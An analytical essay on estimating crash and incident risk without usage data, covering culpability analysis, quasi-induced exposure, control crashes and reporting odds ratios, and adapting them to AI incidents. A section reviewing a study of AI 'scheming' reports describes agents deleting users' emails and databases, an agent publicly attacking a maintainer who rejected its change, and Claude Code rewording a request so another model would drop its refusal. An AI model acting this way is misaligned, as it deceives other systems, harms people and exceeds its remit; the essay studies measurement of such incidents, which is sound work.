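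White also criticises most studies for mixing single-vehicle crashes with collisions between vehicles. Drivers who crash alone are nearly always responsible, so the comparison group of non-responsible drivers comes almost entirely from collisions between vehicles. Single-vehicle crashes happen more often at night and on rural roads, where drug use may be more common anyway. The two groups then come from different traffic, so exposure no longer cancels. In the French data, THC was twice as common in single-vehicle crashes as in two-vehicle ones (12.8% and 6.2%). A drug that caused crashes would also produce a gap, so this one does not prove a mismatch. Restricting the analysis to collisions between vehicles avoids the problem, but it discards the crashes in which impairment may matter most.

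White's review is itself one-sided. He admits to a bias towards finding no effect, and he did not look for bias in studies with odds ratios below 1. His criticisms of individual studies may still be right, but they are a poor basis for concluding that the true effect is zero.

### A version for AI incidents

No published study appears to have applied a full culpability analysis to AI incidents. Teoh and colleagues did something like the step of scoring responsibility when they judged whether automated vehicles were the primary contributors to their crashes. A full analysis would then compare how common a factor, such as a software version, was among responsible and non-responsible vehicles.

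For a coding agent, the factor under study might be the model version or a setting such as broad permissions. Researchers would need incidents that the agent caused and incidents in which it was running but something else was to blame, such as a failed disk or a colleague's faulty instructions. Public databases hold few of the second kind, because news stories rarely cover AI systems that were merely present. A company's internal incident log would be a better source.

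Coders would then score each incident against a list of excuses fixed in advance, which might include ambiguous instructions, broken tools, outdated documents, malicious input, other people's actions and the difficulty of the task. The list has to leave out the factor under study. In a study of whether broad permissions are dangerous, for example, coders could not count overly broad permissions as an excuse for the agent.

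The coders should not know which model or version was involved. Dates, file paths and a model's style of writing can identify it even after its name is deleted, so someone other than the coders could rewrite each account in neutral language before they see it. Two coders should score every incident separately. The researchers should publish three sets of results, with the ambiguous incidents dropped in one, counted as responsible in another and counted as non-responsible in the third.

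The version also has to be recorded for every incident, regardless of fault. If engineers record it only when they suspect the agent, the study has the same flaw as selective drug testing. Automatic logging would prevent this. To check the method, the researchers could include a version with a known serious defect, as the drug studies include alcohol.

Suppose blind coders assign 60 of an old version's incidents to the agent and 40 to other causes, and 90 and 120 for the new version. Total incidents have more than doubled, but the odds ratio for the new version is (90 / 120) ÷ (60 / 40), or 0.5. If both versions encounter other people's mistakes equally often per task and cope with them equally well, the new one causes half as many incidents per task. Since the agent's share of the old version's incidents is p = 0.6, the new version's total risk is 0.7 times the old version's.

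The assumption that n₁ = n₀ may be harder to defend for AI agents than for drivers, because a better model is often better at detecting faulty instructions. Suppose the new version also prevents half of the incidents that other people's mistakes would have caused. Its non-responsible incidents then fall from 120 to 60, and the odds ratio rises to 1. The culpability analysis shows no difference between the versions, even though the new one has half the old one's total risk per task.

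## Estimating exposure from the crashes themselves

When traffic data are missing, researchers can also use the non-responsible drivers in a culpability study to estimate who was on the road. If careless drivers hit whoever happens to be near them, the drivers they hit are a rough sample of the traffic, including its mix of ages, sexes and vehicles. Researchers call this induced exposure, because they infer exposure from crash records instead of measuring it.

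### From Thorpe to the not-at-fault driver

*An Empirical Validation of Quasi-induced Exposure* (Lighthizer, 1989) traces the idea to a 1964 paper by Thorpe, whose method needed no fault labels. Thorpe assumed that only one driver causes each two-vehicle collision, that these drivers have the same mix of ages and sexes as drivers who crash alone, and that the drivers they hit are a random sample of the traffic.

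Let S be a group's share of single-vehicle crashes, T its share of all drivers in two-vehicle collisions, and e its share of the traffic. Half of the drivers in collisions caused them, so T is the average of S and e:

**T = (S + e) / 2, so e = 2T − S**

The group's risk relative to the average driver's is S / e. In Lighthizer's worked example, men are 73% of the drivers in single-vehicle crashes and 76% of those in collisions. Their estimated share of the traffic is 2 × 76 − 73, or 79%, which gives a ratio of 0.92. For women, the corresponding shares are 27% and 24%, which give an estimated 21% of the traffic and a ratio of about 1.3.

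The formula can give impossible results, such as −10% of the traffic for a group with 50% of single-vehicle crashes and 20% of the drivers in collisions. Thorpe's assumption about single-vehicle crashes also failed when Carr tested it in 1969 on 101,000 crash records from Ontario, where the mix of drivers who caused collisions differed from the mix who crashed alone. In the 1980s Mengert compared Thorpe's estimates with exposure measured in the field and found them unacceptable.

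Carr's solution was to use fault labels. He accepted the police officer's view of who was most responsible, treated any parked or stopped vehicle as not at fault, and dropped the fewer than 5% of crashes that had no clear answer. He then used the not-at-fault drivers as the measure of exposure. Most of the later studies described here use or test this version, which is called quasi-induced exposure. Thirty years after Thorpe's paper, Cuthbert (1994), in *An Extension of the Induced Exposure Method of Estimating Driver Risk*, still found none of the existing variants entirely satisfactory.

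### The involvement ratio

The usual result of a quasi-induced exposure study is the relative crash involvement ratio. Zhang, Cai and Li (2023), in *The difference in quasi-induced exposure to crashes involving various hazardous driving actions*, define it as:

**involvement ratio = share of at-fault drivers / share of not-at-fault drivers**

Suppose a group makes up 30% of at-fault drivers and 10% of not-at-fault drivers, giving it an involvement ratio of 3. Everyone else makes up 70% of the first and 90% of the second, a ratio of 0.78. Dividing 3 by 0.78 gives about 3.9, which is the group's risk compared with everyone else's. It is also the odds ratio from a culpability analysis of the same crashes, in which the amount of driving cancels out.

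The two figures differ because the involvement ratio compares a group with the average driver, and the average includes the group itself. The gap grows with the size of the group. A group that made up half the traffic and was 3.9 times as risky as everyone else would have an involvement ratio of only 1.6. Its ratio could never exceed 2, since the group cannot make up more than 100% of at-fault drivers. Involvement ratios for groups of very different sizes are therefore hard to compare unless an analyst converts them first.

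The method depends on which driver is labelled at fault. Some researchers choose the driver cited by police, but Zhang and colleagues describe two problems with this. Officers are more likely to cite people who have been drinking or have a suspended licence, even when those people did not cause the crash, and they seldom cite drivers who have died. Many researchers prefer the dangerous action that the officer recorded, such as failing to yield. In Michigan's records, that information is missing for about 4% of drivers and filed under "other" for another 5%.

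Lighthizer cites a 1986 study by Taylor and DeLong, which found that Michigan police seldom named the wrong driver, and that their mistakes made exposure estimates less precise without biasing them. However, random mistakes bias the relative risk, as they do in a culpability study. If officers named the wrong driver in 10% of crashes, the relative risk of 3.9 in the example would fall to 2.9.

Some crashes have no single correct label. Wasielewski and Evans estimated in 1985 that both drivers contributed to about 40% of the two-car crashes in which a driver died. In less severe crashes, usually only one driver was responsible.

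### When other drivers hit one group more often

Like culpability analysis, the method assumes that other people's mistakes lead to crashes equally often per kilometre for every group. Let R be a group's true relative risk of causing a collision, and let h be how often other drivers hit its members per kilometre, relative to everyone else. Then:

**estimated relative risk = R / h**

| | R | h | Estimated relative risk |
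|---|---|---|---|
| Other drivers hit the group as often as anyone else | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Other drivers hit the group half as often | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| The group provokes twice as many hits | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The second group is scarce among not-at-fault drivers, so the method underestimates how much it drives and makes it look twice as risky as it is. The method also counts the third group's extra collisions as extra traffic, which hides that this group causes twice as many crashes as others do.

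Automated cars show how large this error could be. By Goodall's figures, other drivers hit automated test cars from behind 4.8 times as often per mile as human-driven ones. An analyst who used those hits to measure exposure would overstate the automated cars' mileage, relative to human drivers', by a factor of 4.8 and understate their relative risk by the same factor. Only the part of the difference that came from driving on busier streets would be a fair adjustment. Other drivers hit Waymo's driverless cars from behind 40% less often than human-driven ones, so the same method would make Waymo's cars look about 1.7 times as risky as they are.

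A larger crash database would not remove this error, because crash counts reflect only the product of a group's exposure and its chance of being hit. An analyst needs outside information, such as mileage, to separate the two.

### Testing who hits whom

*Statistical methods to support induced exposure analyses of traffic accident data* (1993) shows how to test one part of the assumption with crash records alone. The test uses a contingency table that sorts crashes by the groups of the at-fault driver and the driver they hit. If at-fault drivers hit other drivers at random from the same traffic, the mix of drivers hit should be the same for every at-fault group. For example, if 60% of the drivers that men hit are men, 60% of the drivers that women hit should also be men.

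Here is an invented record of 1,400 crashes:

| At-fault driver | Hit a young driver | Hit an older driver | Share who hit a young driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 120 | 280 | 30% |
| Older | 140 | 860 | 14% |

The chi-square test compares each count with the count expected under random mixing, which is the row total times the column total, divided by the number of crashes:

**χ² = sum of (observed − expected)² / expected**

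If drivers mixed at random, we would expect 400 × 260 / 1,400, or about 74, crashes in which one young driver hit another, but the record has 120. Adding up all four cells gives a χ² of about 48. For a table of this size, chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so we can clearly reject random mixing.

The example combines 300 crashes at night, when half the drivers on the road were young, with 1,100 by day, when one in ten was. In both settings, young drivers were twice as likely as older ones to cause a collision. But the combined totals give an odds ratio of (400 / 1,000) ÷ (260 / 1,140), or 1.75, rather than 2, because combining the settings hides the fact that young drivers tend to be on the road at the same times.

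Analysing day and night separately gives the correct answer of 2. A simpler calculation that uses only crashes between the two groups gives the same answer. Young drivers hit older ones 280 times, and older drivers hit young ones 140 times, a ratio of 2. This works because the two drivers in a collision were in the same place at the same time, so each crash is a matched pair.

Lighthizer ran this kind of test on Michigan crashes from the 1980s, and the results consistently supported random mixing. However, the test can detect uneven mixing but not the error in h, because if all drivers hit members of one group half as often as expected, every row of the table changes in the same way and the data still pass.

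Zhang and colleagues used the chi-square test on 114,666 two-vehicle crashes in Michigan in 2014 to check whether the mix of not-at-fault drivers depends on what the other driver did wrong. Men were 62% of the drivers hit by someone driving too fast, but only 50% of those hit by someone who failed to stop in time. Heavy vehicles made up 12% of the vehicles hit in the first group and 4% in the second. The differences in age, sex and vehicle type were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

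With so many crashes, even trivial differences would be statistically significant, but these are large enough to matter. They may arise because different mistakes happen on different roads. If speeding crashes are more common on highways with many trucks, the drivers hit in those crashes resemble highway traffic more than traffic in general. An analyst studying who causes speeding crashes should therefore use the drivers hit in those crashes as the comparison group.

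### Checks against observed traffic

To test the whole assumption, researchers need an independent measure of who is on the road. Lighthizer compared not-at-fault drivers with traffic counts on Interstate 94 in southwest Michigan by driver sex and vehicle type. The two agreed reasonably well in qualitative terms, but the statistical support was uneven.

Other early comparisons had mixed results. In 1973 Waller and colleagues asked drivers who were renewing their licences how much they drove. The answers matched the mix of innocent drivers in collisions better than the mix of guilty ones, as the method predicts. A 1978 study of commercial vehicles found that quasi-induced estimates differed considerably from direct estimates of mileage, but could not establish which estimates were better.

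Induced exposure can differ from mileage even when the method works. Waller and colleagues pointed out that induced exposure measures the chance of encountering another vehicle, while mileage counts a mile on an empty road the same as a mile on a crowded one. The two measures should agree only if the groups drive at similar speeds in similar traffic.

More recent studies often use crashes involving three or more vehicles, because a driver drawn into a crash that two others started probably had less influence on it than a driver in a two-vehicle collision. *Validation of not-at-fault driver representativeness assumption for quasi-induced exposure* (2019) compared such drivers in US records of fatal crashes with drivers observed in a national roadside survey. The two groups did not differ significantly in sex, vehicle type, road type or time, and the difference in age was too small to matter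 in practice.

That result makes these additional drivers a useful benchmark, but researchers still have to compare them with the not-at-fault drivers in two-vehicle crashes. *Unlicensed driving among young drivers in North Carolina* treats this comparison as the first step of any analysis and bases it on 90,467 two-vehicle and 9,295 three-vehicle crashes. The check is weaker than it looks if the same habits help people avoid both kinds of crash. Someone who leaves long gaps and watches the mirrors may avoid pile-ups as well as two-vehicle collisions, and would then be missing from both groups.

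According to Zhang and colleagues, much research supports the not-at-fault assumption, but several studies found that it may fail for particular injury severities, road types or regions. The method may therefore not work for a narrow question even if it has been validated in general.

Two designs can also produce different results from the same records. In *Limits of the quasi-induced exposure method*, Lenguerrand, Martin and colleagues (2008) compared quasi-induced exposure with a standard case-control design, which analyses the culpability of drivers from all types of crash. They used data on 10,748 drivers from the French fatal crashes that Laumon's team had studied. With both designs, they found that alcohol and cannabis increase the risk of causing a fatal crash, but they concluded that the designs are not equivalent, mainly because they select different drivers.

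Quasi-induced exposure treats two-vehicle and single-vehicle crashes separately. In two-vehicle crashes, it matches each at-fault driver with the driver they hit. Single-vehicle crashes have no second driver, so the analyst must take a comparison group from elsewhere. Lenguerrand and colleagues prefer the culpability design for estimating the overall effect of a factor such as alcohol on road safety, because it covers every type of crash. However, White's criticism of mixing single-vehicle crashes with collisions applies to that design but not to the matched pairs.

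### Drinking drivers without fault labels

*How Dangerous Are Drinking Drivers?* (Levitt and Porter, 2001) shows how to estimate relative risk from two-car crashes using only whether each driver had been drinking, without knowing who was at fault.

Suppose that D drinking drivers and S sober drivers are on the road in the same area at the same time, and that they meet at random. Meetings between two drinking drivers are then proportional to D², meetings between two sober drivers to S², and mixed meetings to 2DS. Let x be the chance that a drinking driver causes a fatal crash in a given meeting, and y the chance for a sober driver. Either driver can make the mistake, so the expected numbers of crashes are proportional to:

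| Drivers in the crash | Expected crashes |
|---|---|
| Both drinking | D² × 2x |
| One drinking, one sober | 2DS × (x + y) |
| Both sober | S² × 2y |

Squaring the mixed count and dividing by the product of the other two removes D and S entirely. What remains depends only on the relative risk, R = x / y:

**(mixed crashes)² / (both drinking × both sober) = (x + y)² / xy = R + 2 + 1/R**

In an invented example, the record has 70 crashes between two drinking drivers, 720 mixed crashes and 810 between two sober drivers. The left side of the equation is then 720² / (70 × 810), or about 9.14. Both R = 7 and R = 1/7 solve the equation, because the formula treats the two groups symmetrically. To choose between them, the analyst has to assume that drinking makes people more dangerous, which few people would dispute.

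Levitt and Porter concluded that drivers with alcohol in their blood were seven times as likely as sober drivers to cause a fatal crash, and that legally drunk drivers were 13 times as likely. Their method avoids the refusals that affect roadside surveys and the tendency of police to blame the driver who smells of alcohol, but not errors about who had been drinking.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that drivers mix at random. Drinking drivers are often on the road at the same hours and near the same bars, so they meet one another more often than they would by chance. If this doubled the number of crashes between two drinking drivers in the example from 70 to 140, the left side would fall to 4.57 and the estimated relative risk would fall from 7 to 2.1. Researchers can reduce the problem by applying the formula within small areas and short periods, but this leaves few crashes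 to count.

Using fatal crashes can cause an error in the other direction. Suppose drinking drivers are twice as likely as sober ones to die in a given crash, perhaps because fewer of them wear seat belts. If a crash enters the record when either driver dies, the chances of recording a crash between two drinking drivers, a mixed pair and two sober drivers are roughly in the ratio 4 to 3 to 2. The left side of the equation rises by a factor of 3² / (4 × 2), or 1.125, so a true relative risk of 7 appears as 8.2. The bias disappears only if the square of the recording probability q for mixed crashes equals the product of the q values for the other two types.

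### Control crashes for vehicle technology

Studies of vehicle technology often replace the not-at-fault driver with a control event, a recorded event whose frequency depends on exposure but not on the factor under study. Automatic emergency braking, for example, should make a car less likely to hit the vehicle in front but should have little effect on how often other drivers hit the car from behind, so being hit from behind can serve as the control event. For electronic stability control, *Split Register Study* similarly compares crashes that involve a loss of stability with crashes in which stability played no part.

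Fildes, Keall and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of Low Speed Autonomous Emergency Braking in Real-World Rear-End Crashes*, applied this idea to police records from six countries. They compared cars that had low-speed automatic braking, mostly Volvos, with similar cars that lacked it. One country's results were:

| | Ran into another car | Another car ran into it |
|---|---|---|
| With automatic braking | a = 21 | b = 84 |
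| Without automatic braking | c = 202 | d = 435 |

**effectiveness = 1 − (a / b) / (c / d)**

Cars with automatic braking ran into others 0.25 times as often as others ran into them. For cars without it, the ratio was 0.46, so the estimated effectiveness is 1 − 0.25 / 0.46, or 46%. Combining the six countries gave a reduction of 38%, with a 95% interval of 18% to 53%. The interval is wide because the equipped cars ran into others only 88 times in the whole dataset.

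A car that brakes hard by itself may get hit from behind more often, which would increase b and make the technology look better than it is. For this to explain the whole 38%, other drivers would have to hit the equipped cars from behind 61% more often than similar unequipped cars. Fildes and colleagues could not rule out a smaller effect of this kind. They also tried side impacts as the control and found some sign of a lower benefit, but the difference was not significant and the countries recorded side impacts inconsistently.

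Mileage data provide a direct test. PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and NHTSA, collected odometer readings for 8.6 million vehicles and linked almost 280,000 of them to crashes. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) reports that vehicles with automatic braking were hit from behind less often per mile than vehicles without it, or about as often. If the true rate is lower, the method understates the benefit. With 10% fewer hits from behind, a technology that halved front-to-rear crashes would seem to prevent only 44%.

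The test covers only small SUVs and pickup trucks from model years 2018 to 2023, and the mileage data do not include the driver's age or sex. A lower rate of hits from behind could therefore be due to who owns these vehicles rather than to the braking system. The reason does not matter for correcting the exposure estimate.

PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) has since used the method on a much larger scale, drawing on data from 7.7 million crash-involved vehicles in 16 US states. Automatic braking reduced by an estimated 49% the number of crashes in which the equipped vehicle ran into another, and by 55% the number of those in which someone suffered a moderate or worse injury. For all such crashes, whether or not anyone was hurt, the estimated reduction rose from 44% with older versions of the technology to 53% with newer ones.

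Lane departure warning on its own showed no significant benefit in the same study. This is mildly reassuring, because a method that only detected careful owners would tend to find a benefit for every safety feature. The PARTS data showed only which features a vehicle had when it left the factory. If some drivers had switched automatic braking off, its effect when active would be larger than 49%.

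Control crashes adjust for how much people drive, but they cannot fully adjust for how well they drive. A careful driver rarely runs into others but may still be hit from behind as often as anyone else, so if careful people choose cars with automatic braking, part of their good record will look like an effect of the technology. Fildes and colleagues had no data on drivers' age or sex to correct for this. In an earlier study of electronic stability control by some of the same researchers, leaving out adjustments for factors such as driver age, vehicle size and road conditions raised the estimated benefit by 30%.

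## Estimating relative risk for AI systems without usage data

People outside an AI company who want to compare two systems rarely know how much either is used. Road-safety researchers who lack usage data use a control event, such as being hit from behind, as a proxy for exposure. An AI equivalent would have to leave a record and happen to users occasionally, regardless of how safe the system is.

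### Three conditions for a control event

Let M be the recorded number of control events for a system, m their true rate per unit of exposure, and s the probability that one enters the record. Then M = E × m × s, just as N = E × r × q. For two systems, A and B, exposure cancels when each system's incidents are divided by its control events:

**(N_A / M_A) ÷ (N_B / M_B) = (r_A / r_B) × (m_B / m_A) × (q_A / s_A) ÷ (q_B / s_B)**

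The left side is the estimate, and r_A / r_B is the true relative risk. The two are equal if the control event meets three conditions:

- It rises in proportion to use.
- It does not depend on the quality under comparison, so m is the same for a safe system and a dangerous one.
- It enters the record with the same probability as the incidents of interest, so s equals q.

As in culpability analysis, the estimate also holds if s and q differ by the same factor for both systems.

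Suppose system A has 60 recorded cases of data loss and 300 control events, while system B has 40 cases and 100 control events. A has more cases, but its estimated relative risk is (60 / 300) ÷ (40 / 100), or 0.5. If A's maker had prevented half of A's control events without reducing data loss, the estimate would be 1.

### Candidates

No published study appears to have tested a control event for comparing AI systems, so the arguments for and against each of these candidates are untested.

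**Outages.** An outage that affects two companies at once can help compare how much their assistants are used. If a cloud provider fails and takes down both assistants for the same two hours, the complaints about each should roughly reflect how many people were trying to use it. This works only if both sets of users are equally inclined to complain and those two hours are typical. The number of outages does not rise in proportion to use, because a single failure can cut off a thousand users or a hundred million. Total complaints about outages would rise with use, but also with the number of outages, so a company with unreliable servers would seem to have more users than it does, and its systems would look safer than they are.

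**Billing complaints.** Some agencies, such as the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), receive complaints about both charges and harm, so the two are more likely to have similar recording probabilities. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* reports that an FTC database held about 200 complaints against major AI companies. Gizmodo obtained 93 complaints about ChatGPT from one year, ranging from trouble cancelling a subscription to mental illness. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, so hardly any users complain to the FTC, and sorting 93 complaints by type leaves very small groups.

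Billing complaints also depend on how a company sells its product. FedScoop's *Responsive Complaints* (2025), a collection of complaints, includes one from a user who objects to undisclosed limits on a plan promoted as unlimited. Estimating user numbers from billing complaints would make a company that advertises its plans misleadingly appear to have more users than an honest company of the same size. The method would also miss people on free plans, who have no bills to complain about.

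**Attacks that strike at random.** An attacker can hide instructions in a public web page that any agent reading the page will encounter. Two agents that browse similar pages should encounter these attacks equally often per page. But incident databases mostly contain successful attacks, and success depends on how well the agent resists, which may be what an analyst wants to compare. The analyst therefore needs to count all attempts, not only successful ones. Researchers could put harmless marked text on many ordinary pages and use server logs to count visits from each company's agents. This would undercount agents that identify themselves as ordinary browsers.

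Encounters between agents from different makers resemble two-car collisions, because each encounter adds equally to both sides' exposure. Suppose maker A's agents deceive maker B's agents 30 times, and B's deceive A's 10 times. The ratio of 3 is A's relative risk only if both makers' agents are equally easy to deceive. If B's agents are twice as easy to deceive as A's, A's relative risk is 1.5.

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes one such encounter, in which Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked Google's Gemini to transcribe a video. Gemini refused, so Claude Code rewrote its request to present the job as help for people with hearing impairments, and Gemini complied. One difficulty is that Claude Code was using Gemini as a tool, and a model that only answers requests has fewer chances to deceive than the one making them.

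### "Scheming in the wild"

The same study comes closest to correcting a count of AI incidents without usage data. It comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, which also runs the Loss of Control Observatory. The study defines scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that a system's users or developers did not intend, but its count also includes "scheming-related" behaviour that is only covert or only contrary to what people wanted.

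They searched X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained an image or a link to a shared chat, and used either a word related to scheming or an expression of alarm. The search returned 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model, instructed to keep borderline cases, narrowed these to 183,420 reports.

A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored each report from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence. A claim without evidence scores 2. A score of 5 requires a transcript or screenshot that is more plausibly explained by scheming or related behaviour than by ordinary error. A 9 requires unambiguous evidence of serious behaviour that is strategic and covert. The model was instructed to choose the lower score when in doubt.

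895 posts scored at least 5. Many described the same event, and 112 concerned one agent that deleted a user's emails. Merging duplicates left 698 incidents, of which 516 scored exactly 5, one scored 8 and none scored 9. In the highest-scoring incident, an agent offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post attacking him.

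The merging was imperfect. For example, the researchers counted five posts about the coding tool Replit as five incidents, although by their own description two of the posts reported the same deleted database and two others reported the same deleted code. Errors of this size hardly affect the total.

### How reliable is the scoring?

To check the scores, two experts rated 52 posts. Their agreement with each other was 0.70 on a weighted Cohen's kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily, and the model's agreement with their consensus was 0.77. The model's higher figure does not show that it is a better judge than a person, because an average of two people's scores is steadier than either person's alone. The figure is also probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose the model, Opus 4.6, for doing best of nine models on these same 52 posts.

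The test also could not detect rare errors, which matter here because only about one report in 200 scored 5 or more. If the model wrongly gave a 5 to one harmless report in 500, it would add about 365 false posts, or 41% of the 895. However, if the error rate stayed constant, the number of errors would grow only as fast as the number of reports, so errors could not explain a much faster rise in incidents.

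### What the comparison series control for

Incidents did rise much faster than the two series the researchers used for comparison:

| | 12 October to 12 November | 9 February to 12 March | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
| Reports that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |

The rise in incidents is too large to attribute to chance (p = 5.2 × 10⁻¹²). In a regression that allowed for both comparison series, the trend remained significant, but its daily coefficient fell from 0.013 to 0.008, which lowers the estimated growth from about 47% a month to about 27%.

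The comparison series partly control for attention. If more people on X started discussing AI, or became more willing to post screenshots of its mistakes, all three series would tend to rise together. Dividing incidents by reports removes that shared growth and leaves growth by a factor of about 2.9.

That factor still includes any growth in the use of agents. People complain on X about chatbots, image generators and AI in general, whereas many of the incidents involve agents that write code, run commands or manage email, so agent use could triple while negative posts about AI grew by a third. If people used agents 2.9 times as much in the last month as in the first, that growth could explain the whole factor without any change in the incident rate per task. Growth on that scale is plausible, because the period included the launch of OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents,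 and of several new models built for agent work.

The behaviour under study also affects the comparison series. Posts about a real incident count as reports too, so a true increase in scheming would raise both the incident count and the comparison series, and dividing one by the other would understate the increase.

The recording probabilities also differ, because a post can express a negative reaction without any proof, but an incident needs good evidence to score 5. Since 74% of the incidents scored exactly 5, slightly better screenshots could have moved many posts from 4 to 5 without any change in how agents behaved.

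Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They say the increase could reflect a greater propensity to scheme, wider deployment of agents, heavier use of them or changes in reporting. To measure propensity, they would need to know how many times a model could have schemed but did not, which they cannot learn with their method. They add that X over-represents technology professionals, that confidentiality stops many developers from posting, and that some screenshots may be fake. They also accept that misunderstood instructions could explain some of the worst harms, such as deleted databases.

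The observatory's later figures are hard to interpret for similar reasons. It counted 306 incidents in July 2026, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). That is about ten a day, the same as in the last month of the study. So either July was not the record that The News International reported, or the observatory has changed how it counts and the two figures are not comparable.

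Screenshots of agents doing routine work might be a better control. Their number should rise with agent use, and they come from the same platform and many of the same people. Nobody appears to have tried this. The most likely problem is that people will stop posting routine work once agents are no longer new but keep posting disasters, which would make agents look increasingly dangerous.

### The reporting odds ratio in drug safety

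Drug regulators also work without a denominator. Health professionals, manufacturers and patients send them reports of suspected side effects, but the total number of people who took each drug is unknown. As *Detecting adverse high-order drug combinations from individual case safety reports* (2025) explains, such reports therefore cannot provide true incidence rates. Analysts instead ask whether a reaction is unusually common among one drug's reports. Here is an invented example:

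| | Reports of liver injury | Reports of other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Drug X | a = 20 | b = 180 |
| All other drugs | c = 500 | d = 9,500 |

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) and its 95% interval are:

**ROR = (a / b) ÷ (c / d) = ad / bc**

**95% interval = exp(ln ROR ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d))**

The ROR for drug X is 2.1, with an interval of 1.3 to 3.4. Analysts usually call a result a signal if the lower limit is above 1. *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination*, a study of two cancer drugs, also required at least three reports of the reaction.

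A simpler measure, the proportional reporting ratio, divides the share of drug X's reports that mention liver injury (10%) by the share for other drugs (5%), which gives 2. *The reporting odds ratio and its advantages over the proportional reporting ratio* (2004) argues that this ratio does not estimate relative risk. The ROR can estimate it if analysts treat the database as the source for a case-control study and choose the comparison reports carefully.

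In that design, reports of other reactions serve as control events, so drug X should not affect how often those reactions occur. If drug X also causes nausea, and this adds 200 reports to b, the ROR falls to (20 / 380) ÷ (500 / 9,500) = 1. The signal disappears even though the drug causes as many liver injuries as before.

Other distortions come from who takes a drug and who reports it. *Integrated pharmacovigilance assessment of drug-associated cholangitis*, a study of bile-duct inflammation, lists indication bias, channelling bias and stimulated reporting, and treats its signals only as hypotheses. *Analysis of Factors Associated with Hiccups Using the FAERS Database* adds that people report severe reactions more often than mild ones, and that another drug the patient was taking may be responsible. Each has a likely counterpart in AI incidents:

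| Distortion | In drug reports | Likely counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Indication bias | The illness causes the reaction, not the drug | People already in distress turn to a chatbot for support |
| Channelling bias | Doctors give a new drug to sicker patients | Engineers give the hardest tasks to the newest agent |
| Stimulated reporting | Publicity about a reaction prompts more reports of it | A lawsuit over one chatbot prompts similar complaints about it |
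| Severity | Mild reactions go unreported | Small errors go unreported |
| Other drugs | The report blames the wrong drug | A scam involves several AI tools, but the record names one |

Analysts can reduce some of these biases by choosing a more similar comparison group. *Metabolic Disturbances Associated with Beta-Blocker Therapy* compared each beta-blocker, a type of heart drug, only with other beta-blockers, whose users are more likely to have similar illnesses. It also repeated the analysis using only reports from health professionals. For AI, an analyst could compare each coding agent only with other coding agents.

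### Computing one from an AI incident database

The ROR would correct for one serious bias in AI incident data. Allmendinger and colleagues note that databases built on news coverage over-represent large, English-speaking companies. If journalists are three times as likely to report any incident involving a particular company, both a and b triple and the ROR does not change. The bias remains if the extra coverage favours one type of harm, as it might after a prominent lawsuit.

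Small numbers are the most immediate obstacle. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counted the AI Incident Database's entries by deploying company. Tesla had 39, OpenAI had 20, and the deployer was unknown in 23. If three of OpenAI's 20 entries concerned privacy, compared with 40 of 630 for everyone else, the ROR would be 2.6, but its interval would run from 0.7 to 9.3.

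An analyst would need about 130 entries for the interval around an ROR of 2 to exclude 1, even if the entries were spread evenly between two systems and two types of event. Atherton's summer batch contains 148 incident numbers for all AI systems and all types of harm combined.

Allmendinger and colleagues' merged collection is large enough for some comparisons between companies, but comparing models would require more detail. The researchers linked each incident to the provider and deployer of the AI system, but not to the maker of a component such as a general-purpose model. If a start-up's chatbot runs on another company's model, an incident would be linked only to the start-up. Calculating an ROR for a particular model would require entries that name the model and version, with one entry per event and the same harm categories for every system.

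A large and detailed database would still lack suitable control events. Suppose one assistant causes every type of harm twice as often per task as its rivals. Each type then makes up the same share of its incidents as of theirs, so its ROR is 1 for every type. An analyst could learn that an assistant's incidents involve privacy unusually often, but not whether the assistant is safer overall. Comparing overall safety requires control events in the b and d cells that happen equally often per task with every assistant, and public databases hold few of these.

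## Safety claims for self-driving cars

Companies that run self-driving cars know how far the cars drive, so they need no substitute for usage data. In two of the best-known safety claims, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and Tesla's figures for highways imply 83% fewer major collisions than the US average. Both companies divide crashes by miles, but Waymo's figure is much stronger evidence because of which crashes it counts and its benchmark, the human crash rate it uses for comparison.

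### Waymo's results

Waymo's regularly updated web page *Safety Impact* covers 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta up to June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
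| Airbag deployed in the car itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo counts these crashes regardless of fault, so the results don't depend on fault labels. The reduction varies by type of crash. There were 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions than expected (15 rather than 404), but only 48% fewer front-to-rear crashes (88 rather than 169).

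The percentages imply that Waymo's cars were in three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 predicted from the benchmark. Allowing for chance, the true reduction probably lies between 85% and 99%. Waymo uses police reports to decide whether an injury was serious, and marks a case "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. With so few serious crashes, three more among the unknown cases would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%.

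### How Waymo builds its benchmark

The benchmark starts with police-reported crashes and traffic volumes in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers keep only passenger vehicles, and they leave out freeways because Waymo's cars have driven few miles on them.

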